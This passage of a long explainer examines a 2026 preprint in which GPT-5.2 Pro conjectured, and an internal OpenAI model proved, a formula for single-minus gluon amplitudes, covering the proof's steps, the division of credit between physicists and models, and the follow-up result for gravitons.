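is positive. A single cut where this happens is enough to make V zero. Guevara and colleagues say that a "weighted-variance identity" guarantees such a cut, but they don't write the identity out. It is

Σ Ω_L Ω_R (z̃_R − z̃_L)(z̃ⱼ₊₁ − z̃ⱼ) = Ω Σ ωᵢ (z̃ᵢ − z̄)².

The left sum runs over all the cuts, and the right sum over all the outgoing gluons. Ω is the sum of these gluons' ω's, and z̄ is the weighted average of their z̃'s, which equals z̃₁. The right side is Ω² times the weighted variance of the z̃'s, hence the name.

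To derive it, first write the averages on the left side in terms of single gluons:

Ω_L Ω_R (z̃_R − z̃_L) = Σ ωᵢ ωₖ (z̃ₖ − z̃ᵢ),

where i runs over the gluons to the left of the cut and k over those to the right. Now follow one pair, i and k, through the whole sum over cuts. The pair contributes at every cut between gluon i and gluon k, each time multiplied by the step z̃ⱼ₊₁ − z̃ⱼ at that cut. These steps lead from z̃ᵢ to z̃ₖ, so they add up to z̃ₖ − z̃ᵢ. The pair's total contribution is therefore

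ωᵢ ωₖ (z̃ₖ − z̃ᵢ)²,

which can't be negative. Adding up all the pairs gives the right side of the identity, because both equal Ω Σ ωᵢz̃ᵢ² − (Σ ωᵢz̃ᵢ)².

The sum over cuts is thus positive, so at least one of its terms is positive. At that cut the two brackets have the same sign, the step function in V is zero, and the whole product is zero. (The variance vanishes if all the outgoing z̃'s are equal, but then all the brackets are zero as well and their signs are undefined.)

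OpenAI's *gluon to graviton paper* (2026), a chat transcript in which GPT-5.2 Pro adapts the method to gravity, contains a more general form of the same argument. This version replaces the list of gluons with a tree, and the steps between two particles follow the path that joins them.

The color order 1, 3, 2, 4 illustrates the identity. With the momenta from the decoupling test, the outgoing z̃'s are 1, 0 and 5, and all the ω's are 1.

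| Cut | Ω_L Ω_R | z̃_R − z̃_L | Step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first gluon | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −3 |
| After the second gluon | 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 45 |

The products add up to 42, which equals the sum over pairs, 1 + 16 + 25. The positive product at the second cut makes V zero and the negative product at the first cut makes V̄ zero, so this color order has zero amplitude, as the averaging rule also predicts.

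An even quicker argument shows that V must vanish for a list. V can be nonzero only if every step leads away from the overall average. Suppose the first z̃ is below that average. The first step then has to go down, which lowers the running average, so the next step has to go down too, and so on. Every z̃ would then be below the average of the list, which is impossible. If the first z̃ is above the average, the same argument applies with the directions reversed.

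Both arguments need positive ω's. In the four-gluon example outside R₁, with λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (−1, −1) and λ̃₄ = (2, 3), the terms in the sum over cuts are 2 and 1, both positive, yet V is 1. The negative ω₃ reverses the signs that the brackets [23] and [34] would otherwise have from the order of the z̃'s, so a positive term no longer makes the step function zero.

### The connection with time ordering

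Guevara and colleagues call the vanishing of V a causality condition. They compare it to the largest-time equation of time-ordered perturbation theory, a way to calculate amplitudes that tracks the order in which interactions happen. In that equation, contributions cancel in pairs that differ only in how they treat the latest interaction.

The comparison comes from the Fourier transform behind the recursion, in which the b's in the fractions 1/(b + iε) act as energies. The transform gives the difference between two products of step functions, one for each direction of time, and these products become V and V̄. In their later paper on gravity, Guevara and colleagues call V's counterpart "retarded" and V̄'s counterpart "advanced". When all the ω's in a list of particles are positive, the retarded part vanishes, leaving only the advanced part.

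This may well be how someone familiar with time-ordered methods would come to suspect that V is zero. But the proof needs only the inequality for the averages.

### Step 2: the recursion collapses

The recursion cuts the list 2, …, n into consecutive parts and treats each part as a single gluon. In R₁, each part has a positive ω and a z̃ that is a weighted average, so Step 1 also applies to lists of parts.

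This makes every preamplitude of two or more gluons zero. For a pair, it is zero by definition. For longer runs, each term in the preamplitude contains a V with at least three entries. The run of five that first matters at seven gluons has

Ā₂₃₄₅₆ = −V₂₃₄₅₆ + V₂₃₄,₅,₆ V₂₃₄ + V₂,₃₄₅,₆ V₃₄₅ + V₂,₃,₄₅₆ V₄₅₆.

Here a group such as 234 counts as one entry. All four terms are zero in R₁. The nested preamplitudes that could have broken the pattern at seven gluons appear in the general recursion but have no effect in the decay region.

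Only single gluons now have a nonzero preamplitude, and theirs is 1. Of all the ways to cut the list, only 2|3|…|n survives. For seven gluons, this removes ten of the eleven partitions that contribute in general. The amplitude is V̄ − V for the full list of outgoing gluons, and V is zero, so

A₁…ₙ = V̄₂…ₙ.

In R₁, the recursion has to leave out the incoming gluon, gluon 1. If it left out gluon n instead, as in the general five-gluon calculation, the list would include gluon 1, whose ω is negative, and Step 1 would not apply.

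### Step 3: V̄ is the product

The last step rewrites V̄ in terms of signs. For the gap between gluons m and m + 1, V̄ contains the factor

sgₘ,ₘ₊₁ Θ([2…m, m+1…n] / [m,m+1]).

Conservation of momentum turns the bracket in the numerator into [1,2…m]. As in the four-gluon calculation,

sg(y) Θ(x/y) = ½ (sg x + sg y),

so the factor becomes ½ (sgₘ,ₘ₊₁ + sg₁,₂…ₘ). There are n − 2 gaps, and multiplying their factors together gives the formula that GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured.

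Step 3 uses only conservation of momentum, not the decay region, so the product equals V̄ for any half-collinear momenta. But the claim that V̄ is the whole amplitude fails outside R₁.

### Was it a "formal proof"?

OpenAI says that its internal model produced "a formal proof" of the formula, which almost certainly means an ordinary written proof. Many mathematicians and computer scientists use the term for a proof written for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step mechanically. Neither the announcement nor the preprint names a proof assistant, and a machine-checked proof would have been worth mentioning in both. Both mention checks by people instead. The preprint describes a check by hand with the Berends–Giele recursion and introduces the proof's three steps as a brief sketch.

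A proof assistant would add some certainty about the three steps, but these concern the signs of sums of real numbers and are short enough to check by hand once the missing identity is filled in. Certainty would be more useful for the earlier physical claim that the recursion gives the right gluon amplitude. That claim depends on how the preprint's appendices handle the delta functions, the iε and the limit in which the last gluon becomes a real particle. A computer-checked proof that started from the definitions of V and V̄ would assume all of this.

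*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, explains that a proof assistant can't guarantee that a formal statement means what the mathematician meant by it. For the gluon formula, that assurance has to come from elsewhere. Guevara and colleagues report that they checked by explicit calculation that the general solution of the recursion, and not just the product formula, satisfies the soft theorem and the identities between color orders. They leave the details to a later publication. For four gluons, the curved-spacetime calculation in *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$*, which doesn't use their recursion, provides outside support.

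## Which parts were done by people and which by the models?

The published accounts agree that the physicists calculated the first cases, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the general formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. They disagree about who came up with the decay region, what kind of system the internal model was, and what information it started with.

Most of the detail comes from Lupsasca, who joined OpenAI in October 2025. He wrote the company's announcement, answered readers on Hacker News (2026) and described the work at length on the Latent Space podcast. StationLM's *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026) contains a machine transcript of that interview. Strominger, who works at Harvard, gave his account in the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* Their accounts fit together well, but Strominger was OpenAI's guest for part of the work, so neither man is an outsider.

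### A year of work by hand

According to Lupsasca, Guevara, Skinner and Strominger realized about a year before the preprint that the amplitude can be nonzero, a step Witten had not taken. Lupsasca says this insight, as distinct from the short formula, came from the humans.

Guevara then did most of the calculating. Lupsasca calls him the "unsung hero" and says that nobody had got past six gluons because writing out the seven-gluon formula would have been too unpleasant. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, the introduction to the podcast episode, claims that the team made no real progress in more than a year. That is unfair to the three physicists, who had a recursion for any number of gluons and explicit formulas for up to six, and lacked only a short version.

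They had also given Guevara's expression to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, but "it just fumbled", Strominger told the Harvard Gazette. He attributes the later success to a much better model.

The model was probably the main difference, though not the only one. By early 2026 the physicists had a colleague whose job was to get OpenAI's models to do physics, and the way someone asks can matter a great deal. According to Latent Space, Lupsasca had earlier given GPT-5 a problem from one of his own papers on black holes and got no answer. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, suggested starting with an easier textbook problem. GPT-5 solved it and then reproduced the paper's result.

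### The sessions with GPT-5.2 Pro

Lupsasca invited Strominger, his former doctoral advisor, to bring a hard problem to OpenAI in early 2026. Neither expected a breakthrough. Lupsasca planned to try this with a different physicist every month and use the failures to learn how to improve the models.

According to the Harvard Gazette, Strominger wanted a problem that a serious joint effort had failed to solve but that was understood well enough to state clearly. He chose the single-minus amplitudes. Unlike in many research problems, the physicists knew exactly what they were looking for and could test any proposed formula against Guevara's results for three to six gluons.

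The work began about a week before Strominger's trip. He, Guevara, Skinner and Lupsasca each tried different things in many chats with GPT-5.2 Pro, which any paying customer could use. As Lupsasca recalls in StationLM's transcript, they first gave the model the five-gluon formula and asked for something simpler. GPT-5.2 Pro replied with a short product that holds under an extra assumption that amounts to restricting the momenta to the decay region.

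During the exchange, the model reported that it had written a Python program and checked all 5,000 possibilities. Lupsasca doesn't explain what these possibilities were. The five-gluon formula depends only on ten signs, which can be combined in at most 1,024 ways, so trying every combination is practical. The 5,000 possibilities must be something else, perhaps candidates for the shorter formula.

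GPT-5.2 Pro then shortened the six-gluon formula in the same way. The physicists next asked whether it could guess a formula for any number of gluons. Krohn says in the podcast retelling *AI Making Theoretical Physics Breakthroughs* that the model answered within minutes and called its formula "the obvious generalization". Strominger said this was like dealing with one of his more presumptuous colleagues.

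GPT-5.2 Pro typically worked for about 20 minutes before each reply, and Lupsasca says the whole process took several exchanges rather than days. But it could not prove its guess. The internal model's later run took 12 hours, which some readers on Hacker News mistook for the time GPT-5.2 Pro had needed to find the formula.

Lupsasca likes to say that they solved the problem before Strominger got off the plane, probably meaning that they had the formula. In the preprint's acknowledgments, Strominger thanks OpenAI for its hospitality and says he completed the project there, and the Harvard Gazette describes the visit as a chance to put the problem to OpenAI's in-house model. The proof may therefore have come during the visit or after it. None of these accounts gives a date for the 12-hour run.

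### The 12-hour run and the week of checking

For the proof, the team used a stronger model that OpenAI had not released and that Strominger nicknamed "Super Chat". They started a fresh session and, according to Lupsasca, stated the problem very precisely, told the model to look in the decay region and did not give it the formula. After about 12 hours, the model returned the same formula with a proof.

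Lupsasca says the proof in the preprint is basically what the AI produced. The physicists spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Neither the preprint nor the announcement includes the model's original output, so it is hard to tell how much they changed. For example, the model may or may not have spelled out the variance identity that the preprint only names.

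Latent Space adds that the model proved the formula with a technique unknown to the authors. This is doubtful, because Guevara and colleagues say the proof draws on time-ordered perturbation theory, which physicists have used for decades. In the interview, Lupsasca says that an unexpected piece of mathematics surprised his coauthors, but he is talking about their later paper on gravitons. Latent Space may have confused the two papers in its introduction to the episode.

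The table shows the most likely division of labor.

| Task | Who did it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Realizing that the amplitude can be nonzero | Guevara, Skinner and Strominger | StationLM, Harvard Gazette |
| Formulas for three to six gluons | The physicists, mainly Guevara | StationLM, OpenAI |
| Choosing the problem for the models | Strominger, at Lupsasca's invitation | Harvard Gazette |
| Finding the decay region | GPT-5.2 Pro, in discussion with the physicists | StationLM |
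| Short formulas in that region | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI, StationLM |
| Guessing the formula for any number of gluons | GPT-5.2 Pro | Guevara and colleagues |
| Finding the formula again and proving it | The internal model | OpenAI, StationLM |
| Checking the result by hand | The physicists | Guevara and colleagues, Harvard Gazette |

The preprint alone gives a different impression of the fifth row. It credits GPT-5.2 Pro with conjecturing the general formula and the internal model with proving it, but it introduces the short formulas for three to six gluons with "we find". This suggests that the physicists simplified the formulas and GPT-5.2 Pro only continued the pattern, although "we" could be stretched to include OpenAI's models, since OpenAI is one of the authors. The announcement and the interview both credit the simplification to GPT-5.2 Pro. This affects how much credit the model deserves,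 because finding the short formulas was harder than extending them. One of the podcast's hosts remarked that most beginning graduate students could have guessed the general formula from the four short ones.

### Who found the decay region?

The physicists must have found the half-collinear regime before they involved GPT-5.2 Pro, because the formulas they gave it apply only to half-collinear momenta. Latent Space's introduction to its episode credits the model with finding this regime, but it uses the wrong name for what the model found. A footnote to the same passage explains the regime as one particle decaying into n − 1 others, which describes the decay region. The introduction also gives both 30 minutes and 11 minutes for GPT-5's work on Lupsasca's black-hole paper. In the Harvard Gazette, the 11 minutes refer to a different problem, about magnetic fields around pulsars.

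It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 Pro found the decay region by itself. When one of the hosts asked Lupsasca whether the simplification there was already known, he said that, as far as he knew, the model had put it together, and he called this a leap of insight. But he also said there had been a lot of exchange, and in describing the internal model's run, he said "we'd identified" the region as the place to look.

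Most likely, the model proposed the restriction while trying to shorten the five-gluon formula, and the physicists recognized what it meant. One of them may also have given it a hint, since one particle decaying into several is among the first special cases a physicist would think of. It is hard to be more certain than Lupsasca's "as far as I know," because four people were running separate chats.

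Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with OpenAI's, divides the credit differently in its roundup. It says the physicists found the kinematic regime and distinguishes the model's pattern recognition from "the conceptual leap of knowing where to look". This is correct for the half-collinear regime, but choosing the decay region also required knowing where to look. The physicists had searched for a year without finding a short formula, and the one in the preprint appeared only after someone restricted the problem to that region. If GPT-5.2 Pro chose the restriction, Anthropic gives the model too little credit. The roundup relies on the preprint and the announcement, and neither says who first thought of the region.

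### How independent was the second derivation?

Lupsasca regards the internal model's run as extra confirmation. He argues that if a different model finds the same formula from scratch, nobody has given it the answer.

Krohn says instead that the physicists fed the formula into the internal model, which then proved it. Lupsasca was there, and his version agrees with OpenAI's statement that the system came up with the same formula, but he wrote that statement, so it isn't independent evidence. Latent Space gives an account between the two, in which a fresh session received a prompt containing "the context of what they previously learned". That fits Lupsasca's version if the context included the decay region but not the formula. Krohn was summarizing other people's reports and probably compressed the story.

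Even by Lupsasca's account, the model did not start entirely "from scratch". The prompt specified where to look, which the physicists had not known a few weeks earlier, and its request for a general formula suggested that one existed. It is also unclear from his description whether the prompt included the recursion. If it did, the model only had to find the three steps in the preprint. Otherwise, it also had to derive the amplitudes from the theory of gluons, which is a much bigger job.

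So the run shows that the internal model, given a precise question and the right region, could find and prove the general formula without the short formulas to extrapolate from. This assumes that the prompt also left out those short formulas, as Lupsasca's account implies. The run does not show that the model could have solved the problem as it stood in 2025.

Who did which part matters for judging what the model can do, but it doesn't affect whether the formula is true, because anyone who knows the definitions can check the proof.

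### A new model or a scaffold?

Guevara and colleagues refer to "a new internal OpenAI model", while OpenAI's announcement, published a day after the preprint, describes an internal scaffolded version of GPT-5.2. A scaffold is software that runs a language model many times, for example by dividing up the work, saving intermediate results and passing them to the next run. Both descriptions could refer to the same system, since people often call a model and its scaffold together "the model". But a scaffold around GPT-5.2 would mean that a model already on sale could produce the proof with enough time and the right software, while a newly trained model would mean that the proof required abilities the public version lacked.

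Lupsasca's interview gives more support to the second explanation. He says that GPT-5.2 Pro wasn't quite strong enough for the proof, that part of his job is to improve the models' physics, and that the internal model was "extra strong in physics" and could think for a very long time. Both explanations may be partly true. The announcement doesn't describe the method. Readers on Hacker News wondered how a model keeps track of its work for 12 hours. Some guessed that the software regularly summarizes the work and starts again from the summary, and others guessed that it makes many attempts in parallel.

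The answer also affects Lupsasca's argument about confirmation. If the internal system was GPT-5.2 with a scaffold, the two derivations came from closely related models that shared much of their training. Such models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

The announcement's headline, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics*, is accurate only if the system that proved the formula counts as GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula but did not derive it. Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, calls the headline "rather bold". One commenter on Hacker News preferred to say that humans using GPT-5.2 had derived the result, and thought the model's contribution was large enough for an author credit.

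### Did the experts lead the model to the answer?

The most persistent objection on Hacker News was that the physicists might have done more of the work than the announcement indicated. One reader refused to believe the story without seeing the chat log. Another asked whether the physicists already knew of a simpler form and led GPT-5.2 Pro to it. Lupsasca replied that the group had tried and failed to find one. He called the work a collaboration, "but GPT definitely solved the problem for us."

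Experts can steer a model without knowing the answer, for instance by dropping unpromising chats or asking for the five-gluon case first. So the physicists could have helped the models find the formula even though they didn't have it themselves. Lupsasca compares using these models to advising students and postdocs, where much of the skill lies in choosing the question and deciding how much detail to give. With four experts running many chats, there were many opportunities for this kind of help.

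OpenAI's announcement calls methodology "a central aspect of the work" but doesn't include the chat logs, which would show who first mentioned the decay region, how many attempts failed and what the internal model's prompt contained. The company was more open about the follow-up on gravitons. Its *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) links to one of the chats.

The preprint contains even less about method. Lupsasca says the authors wanted to write a physics paper that people would still read years later. Nobody reading a 20-year-old paper cares how its authors loaded MS-DOS from floppy disks, he says, so they left AI out of the abstract and gave it a single paragraph. That is sensible for the preprint, since the formula is correct however they found it, but it is a poor reason to leave the sessions out of the announcement, which presents the result as evidence of what GPT-5.2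 can do. Lupsasca concedes that they could have communicated it better.

Another complaint is that only experts could have got this result, so the credit belongs to them. One commenter compared the headline to "calculator drives new result in theoretical physics". But a calculator carries out an operation that its user has chosen, whereas the physicists asked for a simpler formula without knowing what it would look like or where it would hold. Another commenter suggested comparing GPT-5.2 to a graduate student whose famous advisors appear on the paper, which is closer, particularly for the 12-hour run. The advisors choose a problem and state it clearly, and the student works on it alone and returns with a proof that they have to check.

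Strominger thinks the physicists might have found a clever trick the next day, or never. He also told the Harvard Gazette that for a moment he felt he was working with a creative person, though he called this "all psychological".

### Does OpenAI's interest matter?

Two of the paper's five authors work for OpenAI. Lupsasca is a research scientist there, on leave from Vanderbilt University, and Kevin Weil is a vice president who leads its science program. OpenAI sells GPT-5.2 Pro and benefits if people believe it can do original physics. When Lupsasca introduced himself on Hacker News as an author of the paper, another user asked whether he also worked for OpenAI. The announcement states his affiliation.

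Physicists elsewhere can check the mathematics and have used it, so this conflict of interest is no reason to doubt it. The story of the discovery calls for more caution, because Lupsasca is the main source for the two parts that make the models look most impressive, the model's move to the decay region and the second derivation from scratch. Strominger confirms that the spring attempt failed, that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer and that the internal model proved it. The Harvard Gazette doesn't quote Guevara or Skinner, who were also in the chats and could say more about who suggested what.

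Anthropic, which has no reason to flatter a rival, accepts that GPT-5.2 contributed something the physicists had not found themselves. It contrasts this with an earlier project by the physicist Matt Schwartz, in which Claude carried out calculations under close human supervision. Anthropic also considers the nonzero amplitude the main result and thinks the paper would have been interesting without the short formula. The paper's title supports this view, since it refers to the nonzero amplitude, which people discovered. Yet the physicists had known for about a year that the amplitude was nonzero and were still looking for the formula, which suggests that they considered the work unfinished without it.

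Lupsasca claimed in the Harvard Gazette that this is the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI", which is harder to reconcile with his own account of two results, one of them produced by people. Krohn reports that Zvi Bern, a particle theorist at UCLA, finds nothing revolutionary in the ideas themselves but thinks it is revolutionary that a machine can do this.

### The name on the paper

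The models are not authors of the preprint. They appear in its introduction, in the sentence on who conjectured and who proved the formula. The fifth author is listed as "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI". Weil once studied particle physics, but neither the interview nor the Harvard Gazette attributes any part of the calculation to him. His name seems to represent the company's contribution, which was mainly the two models.

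The five surnames are listed alphabetically (Guevara, Lupsasca, Skinner, Strominger, Weil), so OpenAI's place at the end isn't evidence of how much the physicists valued its contribution. Some commenters on Hacker News dismissed the credit as marketing, and one of them took that placement as a sign that the physicists didn't think much of OpenAI's contribution.

Another commenter pointed to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who has for years listed his computer as a coauthor on some of his papers under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. Putting a company on the author line instead tells readers where the proof came from and leaves a person to answer for it. It also credits OpenAI as a whole, so readers have to find one sentence in the introduction to learn that one model guessed the formula and another proved it.

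## What has followed from the result, and how much does it matter?

On 4 March 2026, three weeks after the gluon preprint, its five authors published a similar paper on gravity. They had given the gluon paper to GPT-5.2 Pro and asked for the same calculation with gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity as gluons carry the strong force. They found that single-minus graviton amplitudes are also nonzero in the half-collinear regime, and that a short product again describes them in part of the decay region. This is the closest thing to a repeat of the experiment, although the model now had a worked example to follow.

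### From signs to sizes

Gravitons have no color, so their amplitude has no color order, and exchanging any two of them leaves the stripped amplitude M unchanged. M also depends on how large the brackets are, whereas the gluon amplitude depends only on their signs. For three and four gravitons,

M₁₂₃ = |[12]|

M₁₂₃₄ = ½ ( |[12]| |[34]| + |[13]| |[24]| + |[14]| |[23]| ).

The four-gluon formula looks similar, with signs in place of absolute values, but it has only two terms. It pairs gluon 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but not 1 with 3, because gluons 1 and 3 aren't neighbors in the color order.

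In the graviton paper, the last graviton is the incoming one and has minus helicity. Take the momenta of the earlier four-gluon example with the labels moved to match:

λ̃₁ = (1, 0), λ̃₂ = (1, 1), λ̃₃ = (1, 5), λ̃₄ = (−3, −6).

The three products are 1 × 9, 5 × 3 and 6 × 4, so the amplitude is ½ (9 + 15 + 24) = 24. Doubling every λ̃ would multiply it by 16, while the gluon amplitude would stay at 1.

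The missing color order also changes the recursion. For gluons, V and V̄ have one factor for every gap in a list, and the list is a chain in color order. Gravitons have no preferred chain, so V and V̄ become sums over every way of linking them into a Cayley tree, a diagram in which each graviton is a point and lines connect all the points without forming a loop. In a Feynman diagram, by contrast, the lines stand for particles and the points for their meetings. Three points can form 3 Cayley trees, four points 16, and five points 125.

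Cutting a line between gravitons u and v splits the tree into two groups. In V̄, the line contributes |[uv]| if the bracket of the two groups has the same sign as [uv], and zero otherwise. In V, it contributes |[uv]| only if the signs are opposite. The value of the tree is the product of the contributions of all its lines.

### Five gravitons: from 44 terms to three factors

For five gravitons, the recursion leaves out graviton 5. It needs V̄ and V for the other four, with 16 trees each. It also needs V for each of the four subsets of three of those gravitons, with 3 trees each. That makes 16 + 16 + 12 = 44 terms.

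The first two steps of the gluon proof also work for gravitons in the decay region. Applying the weighted-average argument to trees shows that every V is zero, which removes 28 terms. The recursion then reduces to V̄ for the four outgoing gravitons. For gluons, V̄ was already a product, so the proof was almost finished at this point. For gravitons, it is a sum of 16 products, and whether a line counts depends on the whole tree around it.

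Guevara and colleagues get further by adding a condition: exactly one outgoing graviton, the "outlier", has a z̃ above that of the incoming graviton. If the outlier is graviton 4 and the others are numbered from the lowest z̃ up, then

z̃₁ < z̃₂ < z̃₃ < z̃₅ < z̃₄.

Since z̃₅ is the weighted average of the four outgoing z̃'s, any group without the outlier has an average below z̃₅, and the rest of the gravitons have an average above it. Testing a line therefore only requires knowing which side the outlier is on. The surviving trees are those in which the labels always increase along the path from any graviton to the outlier.

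In such a tree, graviton 1 has one line leading toward the outlier, which can go to 2, 3 or 4. Graviton 2 can go to 3 or 4, and graviton 3 only to 4. That leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 trees. The three choices are independent, so the sum over trees factors:

M₁₂₃₄₅ = ([21] + [31] + [41]) ([32] + [42]) [43].

For example, let the outgoing gravitons have λ̃ = (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 9), so that z̃₅ = 3 and graviton 4 is the outlier.

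| Graviton 1 joins | Graviton 2 joins | Graviton 3 joins | Product of brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 × 1 × 7 = 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 × 8 × 7 = 56 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 × 1 × 7 = 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 × 8 × 7 = 112 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 × 1 × 7 = 63 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 |

The products add up to 756, and the formula gives (1 + 2 + 9)(1 + 8)(7) = 12 × 9 × 7 = 756.

Guevara and colleagues evaluate the sum with the directed matrix-tree theorem, which turns a sum over trees whose lines all point toward a root into the determinant of a matrix. The matrix in this example has rows (12, −1, −2), (0, 9, −1) and (0, 0, 7). Every entry below the diagonal is zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, again 756. Counting the independent choices gives the same answer without the theorem.

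The formula for n gravitons has n − 2 factors, one for each outgoing graviton except the outlier. Each factor is the sum of that graviton's brackets with every outgoing graviton that has a higher z̃.

The extra condition makes this region smaller than the one for gluons. If the outgoing gravitons have z̃ = 0, 1, 5 and 9 with equal ω's, the average is 3.75, and two of the four values lie above it. Eight of the 16 trees then contribute, and they add up to 1,120, while the product formula would give 720. Guevara and colleagues leave any simplification of the general solution to future work.

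### The same formula from a symmetry

The graviton paper has a second derivation, which has no counterpart in the gluon proof. It uses an infinite-dimensional symmetry group, written Lw₁₊∞, that generates the solutions Roger Penrose found in the 1970s for a simplified theory of gravity. The symmetry leads to a rule for adding one graviton to an amplitude.

To add graviton 1 to the three-graviton amplitude |[23]|, let it merge with each of the others in turn. Each merger adds λ̃₁ to the other graviton's λ̃ and multiplies the amplitude by the size of the bracket between the two. Half the sum is the new amplitude:

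½ ( |[12]| |[12,3]| + |[13]| |[2,13]| + |[14]| |[23]| ).

Conservation of momentum turns [12,3] into [34] and [2,13] into [42], so this is exactly the four-graviton formula.

For more gravitons, the derivation assumes that this rule, which physicists had already established for graviton amplitudes with two minus helicities, also holds for those with one. It also assumes that the amplitude has no jumps or kinks inside the chosen region. The calculation with trees needs neither assumption and gives the same product, which supports both assumptions in that region. Guevara and colleagues don't know whether the symmetry also determines the amplitudes outside the decay region.

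### What the authors asked for, and how long it took

OpenAI published its chat with GPT-5.2 Pro, and Krys, who wrote a doctoral thesis on amplitudes of this kind, lists the prompts. The physicists pasted in the source text of the gluon paper and told the model to understand its two appendices in detail. They then asked it to "generalize this paper to the gravity case", with two warnings about relations that differ between gluons and gravitons. In several later prompts, they only accepted a step the model had offered to take, with replies such as "go ahead" and "yes please do that". Krys had expected the physicists to correct mistakes and point to the right theorems, but found basically no strong steering.

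Two of the prompts did contain more physics. One was "use the matrix tree thm to simplify your expression on Rn". OpenAI credits GPT-5.2 Pro with solving the problem by "a beautiful and surprising technique", the directed matrix-tree theorem, but in this prompt a person tells the model to use a matrix-tree theorem. The list of prompts doesn't show whether the model had mentioned it first. The theorem was also less exotic than OpenAI's description suggests. Physicists already had a sum over Cayley trees for graviton amplitudes with two minus helicities, and the matrix-tree theorem turns that sum into a determinant found by Andrew Hodges. Guevara and colleagues review both in an appendix. The surprising part was probably the use of the directed version.

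The theorem doesn't apply in the full decay region, because each line's contribution depends on the rest of the tree. In the other prompt, which came after that request, the authors asked whether more conditions would simplify V̄ further and suggested, as an example, "a particular ordering of the zbar". The outlier condition is an ordering of this kind. Krys says the AI, not the human, came up with the region, but it seems fairer to say that a person proposed the kind of condition and the model found one that works.

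The internal model's contribution is less clear. The preprint says only that this model and GPT-5.2 Pro "played a significant role at all stages of this project." Krys assumes that the internal model did much of the work in the appendices on the recursion and the symmetry, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

Latent Space reports that GPT-5.2 Pro produced 110 pages of calculations in about a day and that the authors spent the next three weeks checking them. Krys gives a shorter interval, 15 days, because the published chat is dated 17 February. The work probably began earlier, since OpenAI had announced on 13 February that the extension to gravitons already existed. Counting from that announcement gives 19 days, close to Lupsasca's three weeks. OpenAI says that much of this time went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up. Krys thinks people working without AI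 would have needed at least a few weeks, possibly months, to come up with the same ideas and proofs.

The method worked again on gravitons, and faster, but this was an easier test. The model started from a complete paper containing a recursion, a proof and a region to try first. When the physicists brought the gluon problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, they had no short formulas for it. The graviton paper is evidence that the model could carry a long argument over to another theory and repair the steps that no longer worked there.

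### Rich solutions, hardly any scattering

Neither formula predicts anything that an experiment could measure. Half-collinear momenta are a set of measure zero, so momenta chosen at random are never half-collinear. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) note in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* that the amplitudes don't contribute to cross sections, which give collision rates. The amplitudes also need Klein space, or possibly complex momenta, and even there both short formulas cover only part of the half-collinear regime. Both are also tree-level formulas, whereas Krys says comparisons with data from the Large Hadron Collider need a precision of a few percent or better, which requires diagrams with one, two or even three loops.

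The best argument for their importance concerns a puzzle in self-dual Yang–Mills theory, the simplified gluon theory that served as a shortcut in the recursion. Its classical solutions contain only waves of positive helicity. These solutions are enormously varied and are related by an infinite set of symmetries.

Tree amplitudes should contain the same information as classical solutions. Miller explains the link through a construction called a perturbiner. One starts with several weak waves, each with a definite momentum. Because the equations are nonlinear, pairs of waves generate new waves with the combined momentum k, and these interact in turn. Adding up the ways a new wave can arise is the same as adding up tree diagrams. Each new wave has a factor of 1/k². To get an amplitude, one multiplies by k² and lets k² go to zero, which keeps only the waves that can travel away freely.

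In the self-dual theory, the waves disturb each other, but for four or more gluons this last step gives zero at generic momenta, so the waves seem to pass through each other unchanged. The same happens in self-dual gravity. Guevara and colleagues call this a conundrum because the solutions are rich, yet physicists sometimes say that the tree amplitudes vanish for more than three gravitons.

The missing information could be in the nonzero half-collinear amplitudes, which exist for every n. The gravitational version also shows how this might work. Penrose's solutions come from applying the symmetry to empty space, and the amplitudes in the outlier region come from applying the same symmetry to the three-graviton amplitude.

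That makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't yet solve the puzzle. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues write only that the amplitudes "potentially" resolve it and that their structural role remains to be understood. A full answer would rebuild a known classical solution from the amplitudes, or at least show that nothing is lost. Miller's August 2026 review of the self-dual theories cites both preprints, but still argues that one can learn nothing from scattering without including quantum effects, because the tree amplitudes are zero. Miller is unlikely to have been unfamiliar with the work, having been preparing a paper with Guevara at the time.

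OpenAI calls the graviton result a small step toward reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity. The step is small because self-dual gravity is a toy model. Miller notes that it is non-unitary, so its probabilities don't have to add up to one. Solving it completely might offer hints about real gravity but wouldn't provide a theory of it.

### Who has used the result

Miller cites the two preprints and a March 2026 paper by Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues for the claim that these amplitudes are nonzero. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues extended the gluon result to N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, a more symmetric relative of the gluon theory in which every gluon has partner particles with other spins. One expression, a superamplitude, contains the amplitudes for all these particles. In the preprint's coordinates, all of the component amplitudes are equal, so the stripped amplitude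 for gluons also describes their partners.

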